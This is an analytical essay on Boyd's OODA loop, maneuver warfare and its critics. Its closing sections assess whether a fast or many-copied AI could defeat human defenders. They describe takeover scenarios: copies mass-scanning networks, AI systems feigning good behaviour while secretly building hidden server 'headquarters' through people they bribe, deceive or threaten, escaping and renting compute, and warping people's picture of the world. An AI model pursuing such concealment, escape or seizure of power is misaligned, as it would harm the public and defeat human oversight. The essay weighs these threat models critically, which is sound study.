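A fighter pilot can see, decide and act alone, but an army has many of these decision loops running at once. Boyd pointed out that each level of command has its own loop, and that the loops take longer at higher levels because senior commanders have more to consider. The whole army will be slow if every decision has to go to the top.

William Lind, a former adviser to Senator Gary Hart, turned Boyd's ideas into practical advice for the Marines in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985). In Polk's summary, Lind argued that armies that could decentralize, accept disorder and avoid predictable patterns would dominate ground combat. On this view, a force must be decentralized to be fast enough.

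Suppose a company finds an unguarded bridge and has to ask its division for permission to cross. The request goes through the battalion and the regiment, each step takes an hour in either direction, and the division needs two hours to decide. The company gets its answer after eight hours, and by then the enemy may be guarding the bridge. If the company commander is free to decide, the troops can start across in minutes.

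But a company that crosses on its own can't order the division's artillery and fuel to follow it, and if twenty companies each pursue a different opportunity, none of them will get much support. Boyd's answer was to decentralize tactics while senior commanders kept control of the overall aims and resources. He described a mission as a contract in which the superior says what to accomplish and the subordinate decides how, but may object if the task is impossible or the resources are too small. Designating a main effort then lets everyone know whose success matters most.

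Acting this fast depends on people who already think alike. Boyd quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt, who said the German system relied on officers who had received exactly the same training over long years of peace. Critics have questioned how far to trust such postwar accounts. But if Blumentritt was right, an army can't become fast just by telling junior officers to use their judgement, because they must also be able to guess what the others will do.

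Lind's claim is too strong if it means that senior commanders should stay out of the way. Boyd himself cited the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent much of the 1967 war visiting his units by helicopter. Gavish also listened in on his subordinates' radio networks, and once corrected what he considered an entirely false picture of the battle forming at a lower headquarters. Good communications can make central control faster, and some decisions, such as where to send the only reserve, have to be made centrally. Lind's claim is stronger for brief local opportunities, which are often gone before a distant headquarters can answer.

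### Plans, delays and when to stop

Polk also reports that Robert Bateman, an Army captain, objected that the loop suited pilots better than generals. A pilot sees the enemy directly, while a general gets many partial and conflicting reports. A general also has to act through orders, which start new loops at lower levels.

In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) consider the OODA loop sound as a theory of winning and losing but inadequate as a model of a headquarters. It puts too much emphasis on speed because it leaves out "command concepts, planning, exit criteria or system delays". A command concept is the commander's general idea of how to carry out the mission, planning turns that idea into specific tasks, and exit criteria define when to stop. Simpson and colleagues prefer the dynamic OODA loop, a version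 by the researcher Berndt Brehmer that includes these elements.

Including the delays makes it easier to see where a defender could save time. Suppose the 24 hours in the earlier example consist of 6 hours for reports to arrive, 4 to interpret them and decide, 2 to write orders and 12 to move the reserve. If the staff learned to interpret and decide in 1 hour, the total would fall to 21 hours and the response would still be three moves old. If the commander instead kept the reserve close enough to the front to arrive in 3 hours, the total would fall to 15 hours and the response would be two moves old.

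Delayed reports can also make quick decisions harmful. A commander sends a battalion to a threatened bridge, hears nothing for six hours, and sends another. The first battalion may already have been enough, and now there is no reserve for the next bridge. A commander who decided twice as often but received reports no sooner could easily have sent two more. In such a case it is better to wait for the result of one action before taking the next.

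Stopping rules matter most when an attacker is winning. The simple loop always leads back to another observation and action, and has no step for breaking off. So an attacker that keeps going because each move has worked so far may pass its culminating point without noticing.

These objections are stronger against the four-word version of the loop than against Boyd's teaching as a whole. His final diagram includes feedback, and his slides discuss missions, reserves and supplies at length. According to Small Wars Journal, Brehmer observed that the diagram has too many feedback paths to be a single loop. But the diagram gives no durations or stopping conditions, so Brehmer's version is more useful for estimating a defender's response time.

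### How the theory reached the Marine Corps

Boyd's ideas spread through the Marine Corps largely by word of mouth. Michael Wyly, a Marine officer and one of Boyd's main supporters, promoted him and his lectures. According to Hammond, Boyd taught maneuver warfare for five years to every Marine officer who took the basic course at Quantico. Polk thinks the theory appealed to the Corps because Marines often fought first and outnumbered.

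The decisive supporter was General Gray, the head of the Corps. Paul Van Riper, a retired general, describes Gray's role in his foreword to Brown's *A New Conception of War* (2018). In 1988 Gray put him in charge of the Marines' Command and Staff College, with orders to fill the curriculum with history and maneuver warfare. Gray also took the unusual step of asking a junior captain, John Schmitt, to write *Warfighting*, and Schmitt drew on Clausewitz, Sun Tzu and Boyd. Van Riper says Boyd's influence was stronger in the 1997 revision, because Marines had become interested in chaos and complexity theory, which Boyd had been reading about for years.

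The other services took less from Boyd. As of 1999, a Navy manual described the commander's decision cycle as an OODA loop, while the Air Force, Boyd's own service, mentioned the idea only briefly. The Army's draft command manual included the loop with a warning that it greatly simplified a complicated process. Polk still saw Boyd's influence in the Army's 1986 definition of agility, which called for acting again before the enemy could react to the last action.

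Even among Marines, much of Boyd's theory did not last. Van Riper taught at Marine Corps University and lectured at other military colleges from 2004 to 2017, and he met only a handful of officers who knew more about Boyd than the OODA loop. He set up a ten-seminar course on the rest of Boyd's ideas and found it was more popular with Air Force officers than with Marines.

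## The critics' case against maneuver warfare

Many critics of maneuver warfare are soldiers and military historians who accept that armies should move fast and avoid strong positions, but doubt that this advice amounts to a separate way of winning wars. Owen (2008), in *The Manoeuvre Warfare Fraud*, argues that armies adopted the doctrine "largely on ignorance and a lack of intellectual rigor". Others dispute the history behind the doctrine, or think it would have been dangerous for NATO in the Cold War. If the critics are right, the famous fast victories are weaker evidence of what speed can do than they appear.

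### Every battle includes both

Petersen starts from the standard NATO definitions, in which maneuver is movement combined with fire to gain a position of advantage, and attrition is the loss of effectiveness that follows from losing people and equipment. By those definitions, nearly every battle includes both, whatever style the commanders prefer. An armoured brigade that drives into the enemy's rear has maneuvered, and an army that has lost 100 tanks has suffered attrition. Each also makes the other possible, because troops must move to get into firing positions, and their fire opens the gaps they move through.

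The attacker in the ten-sector example relied on both maneuver, to mass its units in one sector, and attrition, to destroy the defenders there. J. F. C. Fuller, a British tank theorist and friend of Liddell Hart, similarly thought that one part of an army had to pin the enemy with a direct attack before another part could get behind them.

Petersen also thinks supporters of maneuver warfare caricature attrition as the choice of unimaginative generals. He cites studies of the First World War, Korea and Vietnam in which commanders chose attrition to spare their own troops. The French army of 1940, which the Marine Corps uses as an example of attrition, had mobile forces and planned to advance into the Low Countries.

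Supporters of maneuver warfare have largely conceded that maneuver and attrition are complementary. Small Wars Journal's *Fraud or Fuzziness* (2008), a reply to Owen by a former teacher of maneuver warfare, agrees and says the hard part is knowing which suits a situation. Its example is Ulysses Grant, who used maneuver at Vicksburg and attrition in Virginia. The Marine Corps made a similar shift between its 1989 manual, which described attrition and maneuver as two distinct styles, and the 1997 version, which treats them as ends of a range.

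The distinction between maneuver and attrition is still useful for describing how an army was beaten. Suppose two armies of 100 units each lose a campaign. One stops fighting after losing 15 units, because the rest have no fuel or orders. The other fights on until it has lost 70. So 85 units in the first army stopped fighting without being destroyed, compared with 30 in the second. A historian could estimate these numbers from loss records without first deciding which style the winning commander had used.

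### A theory that cannot fail

Maneuver theory is hard to test partly because its supporters define it differently. According to Petersen, Liddell Hart emphasized dislocation, Luttwak the disruption of a system, Lind superior tempo, and the British writer Richard Simpkin pre-empting the enemy. Almost any victory fits at least one of these definitions. Lind traced maneuver warfare back to 371 BC, when the Thebans attacked the Spartans' flank at Leuctra. Petersen objects that a clever flank attack falls far short of a complete system of war.

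In *Misconceptions of Maneuver Warfare*, Lind rejected the idea that a few armchair generals had made the doctrine up. "Maneuver warfare is not theory; it is historical fact," he wrote, probably meaning that its supporters had drawn it from real battles. But battles chosen because the method seemed to work can't show how often it fails, and Liddell Hart's survey had the same problem.

One defence separates the doctrine from ordinary good practice. Marine Corps Association's *A Manœuvre Renaissance* describes tactical maneuver as "nothing more than tactical common sense" and uses the British spelling for a wider philosophy of war. This distinction helps only if the philosophy gives advice that common sense would not, which it sometimes does. For instance, the main-effort rule puts reinforcing success ahead of rescuing a unit in trouble. That advice can be tested because it could turn out to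 be wrong.

The strategist Colin Gray instead praised the breadth of Boyd's ideas, calling the OODA loop a grand theory with "an elegant simplicity" and a wide range of uses. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, by the retired Air Force intelligence officer Rob Ehlers, quotes Gray with approval and argues that the loop helps explain initiative at every level of war. This breadth helps an officer who is using the loop to find out where a headquarters loses time, but it makes the loop less useful for predicting who will win, because anyone can say afterwards that the winner observed, oriented, decided and acted better.

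According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the concept of maneuver warfare is fuzzy but not fraudulent. In this account, hardly anyone objects to a higher tempo or to attacking weakness, and most of the disagreement is about how far to decentralize command. Supporters of maneuver are also divided on this, with the German school relying on local initiative and the Soviet school preferring detailed orders from above.

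Its best example of the danger comes from the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines advanced into Kuwait so quickly that they threatened to drive the Iraqis out before the US Army's wide flanking attack could trap them. The Marines had the initiative and a higher tempo than the enemy, as their doctrine recommends, but they nearly spoiled the larger plan. So parts of maneuver doctrine can fail, even if the term "maneuver warfare" is broad enough to cover almost any success.

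### Boyd's sources

Robinson returned to Boyd in the book *The Blind Strategist* (2021), arguing that Boyd built his theory on dishonest history. After the Second World War, the US Army had former German officers write accounts of their campaigns. Peters writes in a review of the book that one of them, General Franz Halder, blamed Hitler for failures that were partly Halder's own. Boyd drew on such German testimony and on Liddell Hart, who had his own reasons to shape the record.

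The political scientist John Mearsheimer had set out those reasons in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988). In the late 1930s, Liddell Hart stressed the strength of the defence and wanted to keep the British army out of another continental war. The German victory in 1940 badly damaged his reputation. Mearsheimer argues that he repaired it by asking captured German generals leading questions, and by coaxing General Heinz Guderian and Erwin Rommel's family into acknowledging his influence. Readers could then take the German victories as proof that the indirect approach worked.

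Jay Luvaas, who had lived in Liddell Hart's house while researching a book, disputed part of this in the US Army War College's *Parameters* (1990). He cited a 1925 passage in which Liddell Hart wanted massed tanks to strike the enemy's communications and command centres. Friedrich von Mellenthin, a former Rommel staff officer, had also told him that Rommel often mentioned Liddell Hart.

But Luvaas agreed that Liddell Hart had put words in the generals' mouths. He recalled that Liddell Hart, after reading the proofs of Luvaas's book, insisted that he add the word "deep" before "strategic penetration" in a description of Liddell Hart's earlier writings. Mearsheimer said deep penetration was what Liddell Hart had failed to appreciate before the war. Luvaas thought Liddell Hart honestly believed he had meant it all along, which makes him less of a fraud but no more reliable as a witness.

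Robinson excuses Boyd for trusting the generals at first, but faults him for refusing to change the theory after more candid German officers, including Mellenthin and Hermann Balck, contradicted it. Ehlers considers this criticism one of the strongest parts of the book, and adds that Boyd broke his own rule about revising ideas in light of new evidence.

Unreliable memoirs don't make the theory false, and other sources establish that Germany quickly defeated Poland, Norway, France, Yugoslavia and Greece. The generals' accounts matter because they explain why it won. If each independent account attributing victory to paralysis doubled the odds that paralysis was the cause, ten would multiply the odds by 1,024. But if all ten repeat one general's story, together they only double the odds, and if he would have told the same story whatever had happened, they add nothing. Research that relies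 less on memoirs should therefore count for more, and Petersen notes that detailed studies of 1940, such as Karl-Heinz Frieser's, make the German victory look partly accidental.

### What German commanders wanted

Robinson also argues that Boyd misunderstood what the Germans were trying to do. Frederick the Great sought decisive battles. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian armies in the wars of 1866 and 1870, tried to surround his enemies, and Alfred von Schlieffen's model was Cannae, where Hannibal encircled and destroyed a Roman army. The German commanders of the Second World War followed the same tradition, moving fast to trap and destroy armies, and any paralysis this caused was a by-product. Ehlers largely accepts this. He thinks the disruption of enemy headquarters and supplies was usually a bonus from the rapid movement that a successful battle required.

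This matters in practice because a trapped army may go on fighting. Suppose the 54 units left over from the ten-sector breakthrough surround 30 defending units. If the defenders give up once they are cut off, all 54 can move on. If they fight, and the attacker needs 30 units to hold the ring around them, only 24 can continue. The attacker is then much closer to its culminating point, even though its maneuver went as planned.

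Fuller came to a similar view from experience. In 1918 he drew up a plan to send tanks against German headquarters, so that the army would already be in disorder when the main attack began. The war ended before anyone could try it. By 1943, after several armies had kept fighting in hopeless positions, he admitted that he had overstated his claim that demoralization would replace destruction as the aim of war.

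Supporters reply that they never promised bloodless victories. Ehlers points out that nearly all the examples in Boyd's main briefing end in major battles. Peters adds that Robinson treats any plan to destroy enemy forces as attrition, however it is carried out. By that standard, the 1991 Gulf War was not maneuver, because the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, intended to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard.

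Ehlers thinks Robinson overlooks the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircraft attacked for 43 days, and the ground offensive took only the last four. They hit Iraqi supplies as well as troops, and avoided the enemy's strengths once its air defences were down. But the better Iraqi divisions could still fight when the ground offensive began, and it took much stronger ground forces to beat them. In this case, disruption seems to have made destruction easier without replacing it. This more modest claim fits the evidence better than Boyd's picture of an enemy collapsing into chaos.

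### A mobile defence of West Germany

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, reformers such as Lind and Luttwak urged NATO to prepare a more mobile defence against the Soviet Union and its allies. In the pure form of this defence, a thin screen would cover the border while a large armoured reserve waited to strike the flank of any breakthrough. Boyd's plan for stopping an armoured attack was similar. In *Maneuver, Mobile Defense and the NATO Central Front*, Mearsheimer (1982) opposed the idea because it would weaken the front line and gamble on a nearly perfect counterattack.

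Keeping a large reserve leaves fewer divisions in the line, so each must hold a wider front. According to *Manoeuvre Warfare As A Challenge To The Former Strategic Concept*, a NATO corps of three divisions held 40 to 70 kilometres of front. Planners wanted each division to cover 12 to 20 kilometres, although some had to cover up to 35. In a 60-kilometre sector, three divisions in the line would hold 20 kilometres each. With one division in reserve, the other two would hold 30 each, and with two in reserve, the third would hold all 60.

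The counterattack also depends on the defender completing four steps: identifying the main attack, authorizing the counterattack, moving the reserve there intact, and striking before the attacker has passed through. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the previous ones have worked, the whole plan has a 41 percent chance. At 90 percent per step, it still fails about a third of the time. NATO would have found these steps unusually hard because armies from several countries held separate sectors and used different tactics. West Germany also did not want to let an invader into its territory in order to cut it off later.

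The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who must find a gap, get through it, reach something vital and cause a collapse. This plan also depends on four successive steps, and speed won't necessarily help with all of them.

Critics of NATO's forward defence thought it was the bigger gamble. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarized their view of it as a "brittle strategy" that would lose all of West Germany once the enemy broke through the forward line. *Mearsheimer's Folly* criticizes Mearsheimer and other analysts of the time for neglecting NATO's actual plans and forces. A forward defence also needed time, because many units had to travel to the border from distant barracks. NATO planners expected perhaps a week of firm warning but thought they might get only 48 hours.

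Wolfgang Schlör, in the same issue of *Parameters* as Luvaas, thought breakthroughs were very likely if the first units to arrive had to cover the whole front alone. He reported a NATO standard of roughly one unit in reserve for every three at the front, and expected the alliance to fall well short of it in the first weeks. He suggested building obstacles such as minefields and antitank ditches to slow the attacker and let fewer troops hold the line. By one estimate he cited, this would free the equivalent of two divisions for the reserve.

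Mearsheimer's objection is convincing against a defence that relies entirely on one large counterattack. It is much weaker as an argument against keeping any reserve, since a defender without one cannot counter a breakthrough. NATO's actual plans combined a covering force, prepared positions and counterattacks. No war tested them, so the debate over which mixture was best couldn't be settled.

### Claims that can be tested

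Recent defenders of maneuver warfare accept that it has become harder. Garrett and Hoffman (2023) argue in *Maneuver Warfare Is Not Dead, But It Must Evolve* that changes in warfare often shift the balance between attack and defence, and that the Marine Corps should update its manual because such a shift is under way. Past successes therefore don't establish how well the same methods would work now.

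Both sides could still accept the narrower claim that surprise and tempo help the attacker when the defender is thinly spread, brittle or badly informed. Ehlers, for example, credits Boyd's ideas with some of the success of the three-week invasion of Iraq in 2003, but he also describes the Iraqi military as weak. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher would have to judge the defender's condition without looking at who won.

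| Defender's condition | A way to measure it | A result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | Number of units that could reach a breach within a day | Surprise attacks succeed just as often where reserves are close |
| Brittle | How long similar units have fought on after losing contact with headquarters | Units that had stopped early in the past hold out as long as the others |
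| Badly informed | Time headquarters took to locate the main attack | Attackers need the same advantage in numbers whether it took an hour or a day |

Surprise is probably the easiest part of the debate to study. The Dupuy Institute's *The Manoeuvre Warfare Fraud* (2024) doubts that numbers can add much to some other parts, but recommends the institute's own quantitative work on surprise to people who discuss maneuver warfare. In the RAND calculations, a defender who had guessed the threatened sectors raised the attacker's break-even ratio by about a sixth, which suggests the size of effect to look for. An effect of that size could decide a close battle, but it wouldn't save a badly outnumbered attacker.

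Tempo is harder to test because a faster decision may also be a worse one. Peters notes that Robinson's book raises the question of whether a slow, accurate OODA loop might beat a fast one that runs on bad information. Suppose one headquarters decides in two hours and is right half the time, while another takes six hours and is right 90 percent of the time. Each has one reserve, which it can commit only once. If the reserve must leave within four hours to be useful, the fast headquarters succeeds half the time and the slow one never does. If the deadline is eight hours, the slow one's success rate is 90 percent and the fast one's is still 50. Peters thinks modern surveillance may make decisions both faster and more accurate, which would remove the trade-off.

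## The case that a fast AI attacker would leave defenders no time

A human headquarters that decides quickly has less time to check its decisions. An AI attacker might avoid this trade-off, because if it thought fast enough, it could check its plan many times and still move first. Several writers have argued that an AI system this fast, or one that could run many copies of itself, might defeat people before they had time to adapt. Their combined argument has five premises.

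1. AI systems can think faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think existing hardware could support 10,000 times.
2. One system can run as a very large number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built his case mainly on this premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes.
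3. The copies can search many computer systems for weaknesses at once. Karnofsky relies on this too, as does a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication.
4. Human institutions take days to years to respond. The Cipher Brief article blames the human approval step in cyber defence, and the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, thinks governments in general are unprepared.
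5. An attacker could finish the decisive steps within that time. Zweibelson imagines wars that machines complete in hours, and Kallberg (2018), in *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond*, made a similar claim about cyberwar between states.

Not all of these writers' arguments depend on every premise. Karnofsky's would still work if AI systems thought no faster than people. Amodei accepts the first two premises, but adds that AI may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

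### Several hundred million workers

Karnofsky imagined an AI with roughly human ability that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. In his example, training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for a year. That number of copies equals about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

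The total depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would be only 30 million copies. But Karnofsky considered the first batch a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Amodei estimated more recently that the computing clusters expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

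Karnofsky assumed that the copies would work together against humanity, because he wanted to show that they could win if they tried. A common objection is that companies and governments with their own AI systems would balance one another. His reply, which depends mostly on the same assumption, was that such a balance is no help if the AI systems side with each other against people. But the number of copies on each side matters more than the total. If half of the 300 million copies worked faithfully for the defenders, they could find and repair weaknesses as fast as the other half could exploit them.

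### Searching everywhere at once

The German assault groups of March 1918 found gaps in the British defences by advancing into them, and many of their soldiers died where there was no gap. An AI attacker could try thousands of computer networks and lose little when an attempt failed. If one network in a thousand has a usable flaw, an attacker who can examine only 100 has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. With 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. The search need not take longer, since 5,000 copies of the AI could each examine one network.

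Computing power, rather than the number of skilled people, would limit such a search. The Cipher Brief quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan making this point about states, whose ability to produce attacks used to depend on how many expert hackers they could recruit.

But finding a gap is much easier than finding a critical vulnerability, since the flawed network might belong to a dentist's office. If only one flaw in 200 leads to something the defenders can't do without, the attacker would have to examine about 200,000 networks to expect one useful result. Copies of the AI make even this search feasible, but they also leave more traces for a defender to find.

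Defenders can use AI to search their own networks, but people usually have to approve the repairs. Suppose a defender's software takes 10 minutes to find an intrusion and propose a fix, and a person takes 50 minutes to approve it. Making the software a hundred times faster would only cut the total from an hour to just over 50 minutes. The Cipher Brief article therefore argues that some cyber defence may need to run without human approval. It adds that a reviewer who cannot properly check the machine's work causes delay without making anyone safer.

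### Why switching speed is not speed of thought

Claims about the speed of AI often start from the difference between transistors and neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times, so the ratio is at least 10 million. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. A machine could then do the work of 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron takes to fire once.

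Current AI systems don't work like this, as Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. For each token, the chip has to do a long series of matrix multiplications, each using the result of the one before.

In Erdil's example, a chip running at 1.41 billion cycles per second needs about 100 microseconds for an efficient matrix multiplication, and a model needs about 200 of these in a row to produce one token. Each token therefore takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles, and the model can write 50 tokens a second. By one estimate in the discussion under the post, this is about 20 times as fast as a person typing quickly, far less than 10 million times as fast.

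Adding chips helps only up to a point. In *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Erdil modelled the time per token as the time chips take to read the model from memory, which falls as more chips share the work, plus the time they take to exchange results, which rises with the number of chips. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, stored at one byte per parameter on Nvidia's H100 chips, the simplest version of his formula gives roughly 0.64(√*N* − 1) + 21.2/*N* milliseconds per token, where *N* is the number of chips.

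| Chips | Reading from memory | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 ms | 0 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 308 |
| 100 | 0.2 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.0 ms | 167 |

Going from 16 chips to 100 makes the model slower. Erdil's full version includes further delays and gives top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens per second for five well-known models.

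Running a model faster also takes chips that could run more copies. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Erdil estimated a maximum of 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips working on a single request. A cheaper arrangement has seven chips serving 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens per second. At that speed, 24 chips could serve more than 400 requests. The comparison probably overstates how many copies are lost, since Erdil ignored cost when he calculated the maximum. But the speed and the number of copies assumed in the first two premises do depend on the same chips, so an attacker can't reach the highest estimates of both at once.

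Other hardware is already faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern cites a test in which specialized chips ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens per second. He expects further gains from simplifying models and building them directly into circuits. In 2026 the blogger Martin Alderson considered 100 to 200 tokens per second fast for ordinary use, but linked to a demonstration that exceeded 10,000.

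Yudkowsky and Soares present their comparison as an illustration of what physics allows, so Erdil's figures don't refute it, but they do show that it is a poor guide to machines an attacker could use soon. Tokens per second are also an imperfect measure of speed, because a system that writes ten times as fast as another but needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem takes just as long.

The case for a fast attacker may hold even without the larger number. A week of continuous human thought would take 17 hours at 10 times human speed, less than two hours at 100 times and one minute at 10,000 times, all shorter than the 24-hour response time in the earlier example of Boyd's theory. The difference between these speeds becomes important for longer plans. Half a year of thought would take 26 minutes at 10,000 times human speed but 18 days at 10 times, long enough for a defender who knew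 about the threat to respond many times over.

### Copies that don't have to ask permission

Human armies struggle to be both fast and coordinated, because companies that act without asking permission may make conflicting decisions. According to General Blumentritt, the German army relied on officers with identical training, which would have helped each guess what the others would do.

Copies of one AI system would have had the same training. If they also shared an aim, each could work out what the others would probably do. A copy that found a weak point in a power company's network might know, before contacting the others, that they would want to exploit it and how. Yudkowsky and Soares add that copies could trade experiences. A person who learns how to get past a new defence has to teach colleagues one at a time, whereas an AI system might pass on the skill by sending a file. Such a force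 could combine what Boyd called harmony and initiative.

The advantage is plausible, but the copies would need to know what the others had found. Suppose 1,000 copies each discover a different weakness, and the attacker has enough computing power to exploit only ten. Each copy can apply the same rule for choosing the best ten, but only after seeing the whole list. The copies would therefore have to communicate, and defenders can watch for their messages or block them. Karnofsky suggested that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other, which would work but could leave a record.

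AI copies with identical training also make the same mistakes. If 100 human commanders each have an independent 10 percent chance of falling for a decoy, about ten will be fooled and the other 90 can carry on. If 100 identical copies see the same decoy, there may be a 10 percent chance that it fools all of them. Boyd warned that a force with harmony but little variety becomes predictable. An attacker could train some copies differently, but the copies would then be less able to predict one another.

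The case also assumes that the AI copies share an aim. Copies given different jobs by different owners may pursue different outcomes, even if they began with the same training.

### An attacker too fast to understand

Boyd wanted to act faster than the enemy could complete a decision loop. Kallberg, who worked at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, thought that a fast enough attacker could prevent the enemy from using the loop at all. He described a "Comprehension Barrier", a speed of attack beyond which only one side can follow what is happening in a computer network. The slower side can't observe anything accurately, because the attackers are anonymous and what it is looking at keeps changing or disappearing. It then can't orient itself and has no basis for a decision, and its actions have no effect on the fight.

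In Kallberg's account, human deliberation fails first, followed by responses that people have authorized in advance and automated ones based on machine learning. The faster side is then alone in what he called the "Zero Domain", a battlefield with no opponent. He accepted that the defender's loop would return if the attacker could not sustain its speed. He offered the idea as a research note, without a worked example or any estimate of how fast an attack would have to be.

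In the earlier table of response times, an attacker made four moves in 24 hours, each with a 30 percent chance of spoiling the defender's response, which left a 24 percent chance that the response still fitted the situation. An attacker that moved every minute would make 1,440 moves in a day. If each still had a 30 percent chance of spoiling the response, the defender would have practically no hope, as Kallberg claimed. But a one-minute move probably changes much less than a six-hour move. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of spoiling the response, the defender's chance would be 0.999 to the power 1,440, which is again 24 percent, so the attacker would gain nothing by moving 360 times as often.

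A fast opponent can gain a great deal when every move matters. Gwern describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors by watching the human player with a high-speed camera. It doesn't need to understand strategy, because it sees which shape the player is forming and chooses the one that beats it. He also mentions share trading, where a firm that is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. In both cases the rules are fixed and the slower side has to keep playing.

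Kallberg's claim is strongest when defenders must understand each intrusion and respond to it inside the network. It is weaker when they can act on much cruder information, for example by cutting the power to a data centre when they see that something is badly wrong there. They would need to know which data centre to switch off, but they wouldn't need to follow the attacker's individual moves.

### What would make an advantage decisive

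Breaking into even thousands of networks falls far short of winning a war against humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition and control the future. Pimpale proposes a narrower test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so.

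Pimpale includes willingness because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political limits on what they will do. In the early Cold War, for example, the United States for some years had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them while the Soviet Union did not. Some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviets caught up, but President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people who would die. An AI attacker might have no such moral or political limits, so the same lead could be more dangerous if an AI held it.

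A decisive attacker must also prevent or survive retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can suffer a devastating first strike and still hit back. Pimpale argues that an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons, remove the leaders who could order their use, or bear the damage. An AI attacker can also lose without anyone firing a missile, if people disconnect enough of its machines.

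Yudkowsky and Soares think a modest advantage may be enough, and point to the Spanish conquistadors. The example supports their view that a small force with better technology can defeat a much larger one, but it is weaker evidence that such a force can win quickly. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztec capital, was driven out of it once, and depended on tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

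How long an attacker needs also depends on how it gets its advantage. Pimpale uses "breakout time" for how long someone would have to control a superintelligent AI to achieve world domination, which might be hours for some methods and much longer for others. The fifth premise holds only if the steps that defenders can see take less time than their response. An attacker could meet this condition in two quite different ways.

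### A sudden strike

An attacker that strikes suddenly starts with little prepared and tries to finish before people can react. Within hours or days, it would need to break into the systems it wants, take control of something vital and protect its own machines. Critics of maneuver warfare distrusted plans like this, which fail if any one step fails. If four independent steps each work 80 percent of the time, all four work only 41 percent of the time.

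Copies of the AI could improve the odds by trying several plans at once. Four independent plans, each with a 41 percent chance of success, would give an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But the plans are unlikely to be independent, because defenders who notice one may shut down the machines the others depend on.

Zweibelson opens with a fictional war of this sort. An American AI system takes control of the country's defences in May 2030, its Chinese rival responds within 12 hours, and hours later the two have destroyed nearly all advanced technology. But the American system gains control by persuading the country's leaders to hand it over, after years of making their citizens rich and healthy. The final attack is fast because people have already given the system access to everything it needs.

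### A concealed build-up

Zweibelson's story is therefore closer to the second way, in which the attacker prepares slowly and in secret. Karnofsky expected hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time as businesses used them more widely, while trying to acquire an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers safe from human interference. People whom the AI had bribed, deceived or threatened might rent the property in their own names. Alternatively, copies of the AI inside a company might pretend to do their assigned work while using its servers for their own purposes.

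He thought there would probably be warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but that people might treat them as isolated faults. He compared this to a revolution, in which a population can seem quiet for years and then rise quickly once people see a chance of winning together. He also thought that even if people kept human-level AI to a small share of the available computers, a single escaped system might make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more machines, and could look to outsiders like an ordinary trading firm.

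During such a build-up, the defenders lose time because they don't know that a contest has begun. Until they notice the attack, it makes no difference how fast they can decide and act. The attacker doesn't need to think quickly either. A system that thinks no faster than a person could spend a year on its preparations if nobody was looking for them.

Speed would still reduce the risk of discovery. If defenders have a 2 percent chance of finding the attacker's headquarters each week, it has an 82 percent chance of staying hidden for ten weeks and a 35 percent chance for a year. Several headquarters would protect the attacker from losing everything in one raid, but would give defenders more to find. With ten, each as hard to find as the first, there is almost no chance that all would stay hidden for a year. Karnofsky answered that defenders who found one might still not understand how large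 the threat was.

This is close to Liddell Hart's ideal of a position so favorable that it either decides the outcome by itself, as at Ulm, or makes the battle a formality. Zweibelson prefers the older version in Sun Tzu, who praised winning without a battle, and takes it to an extreme. In what he calls a "phantasmal war", an AI system would distort people's picture of the world so thoroughly that they might never learn they had lost. He doesn't describe a mechanism in enough detail to test, and his examples include satellites exploding and operators locked out of their weapons, which people would notice.

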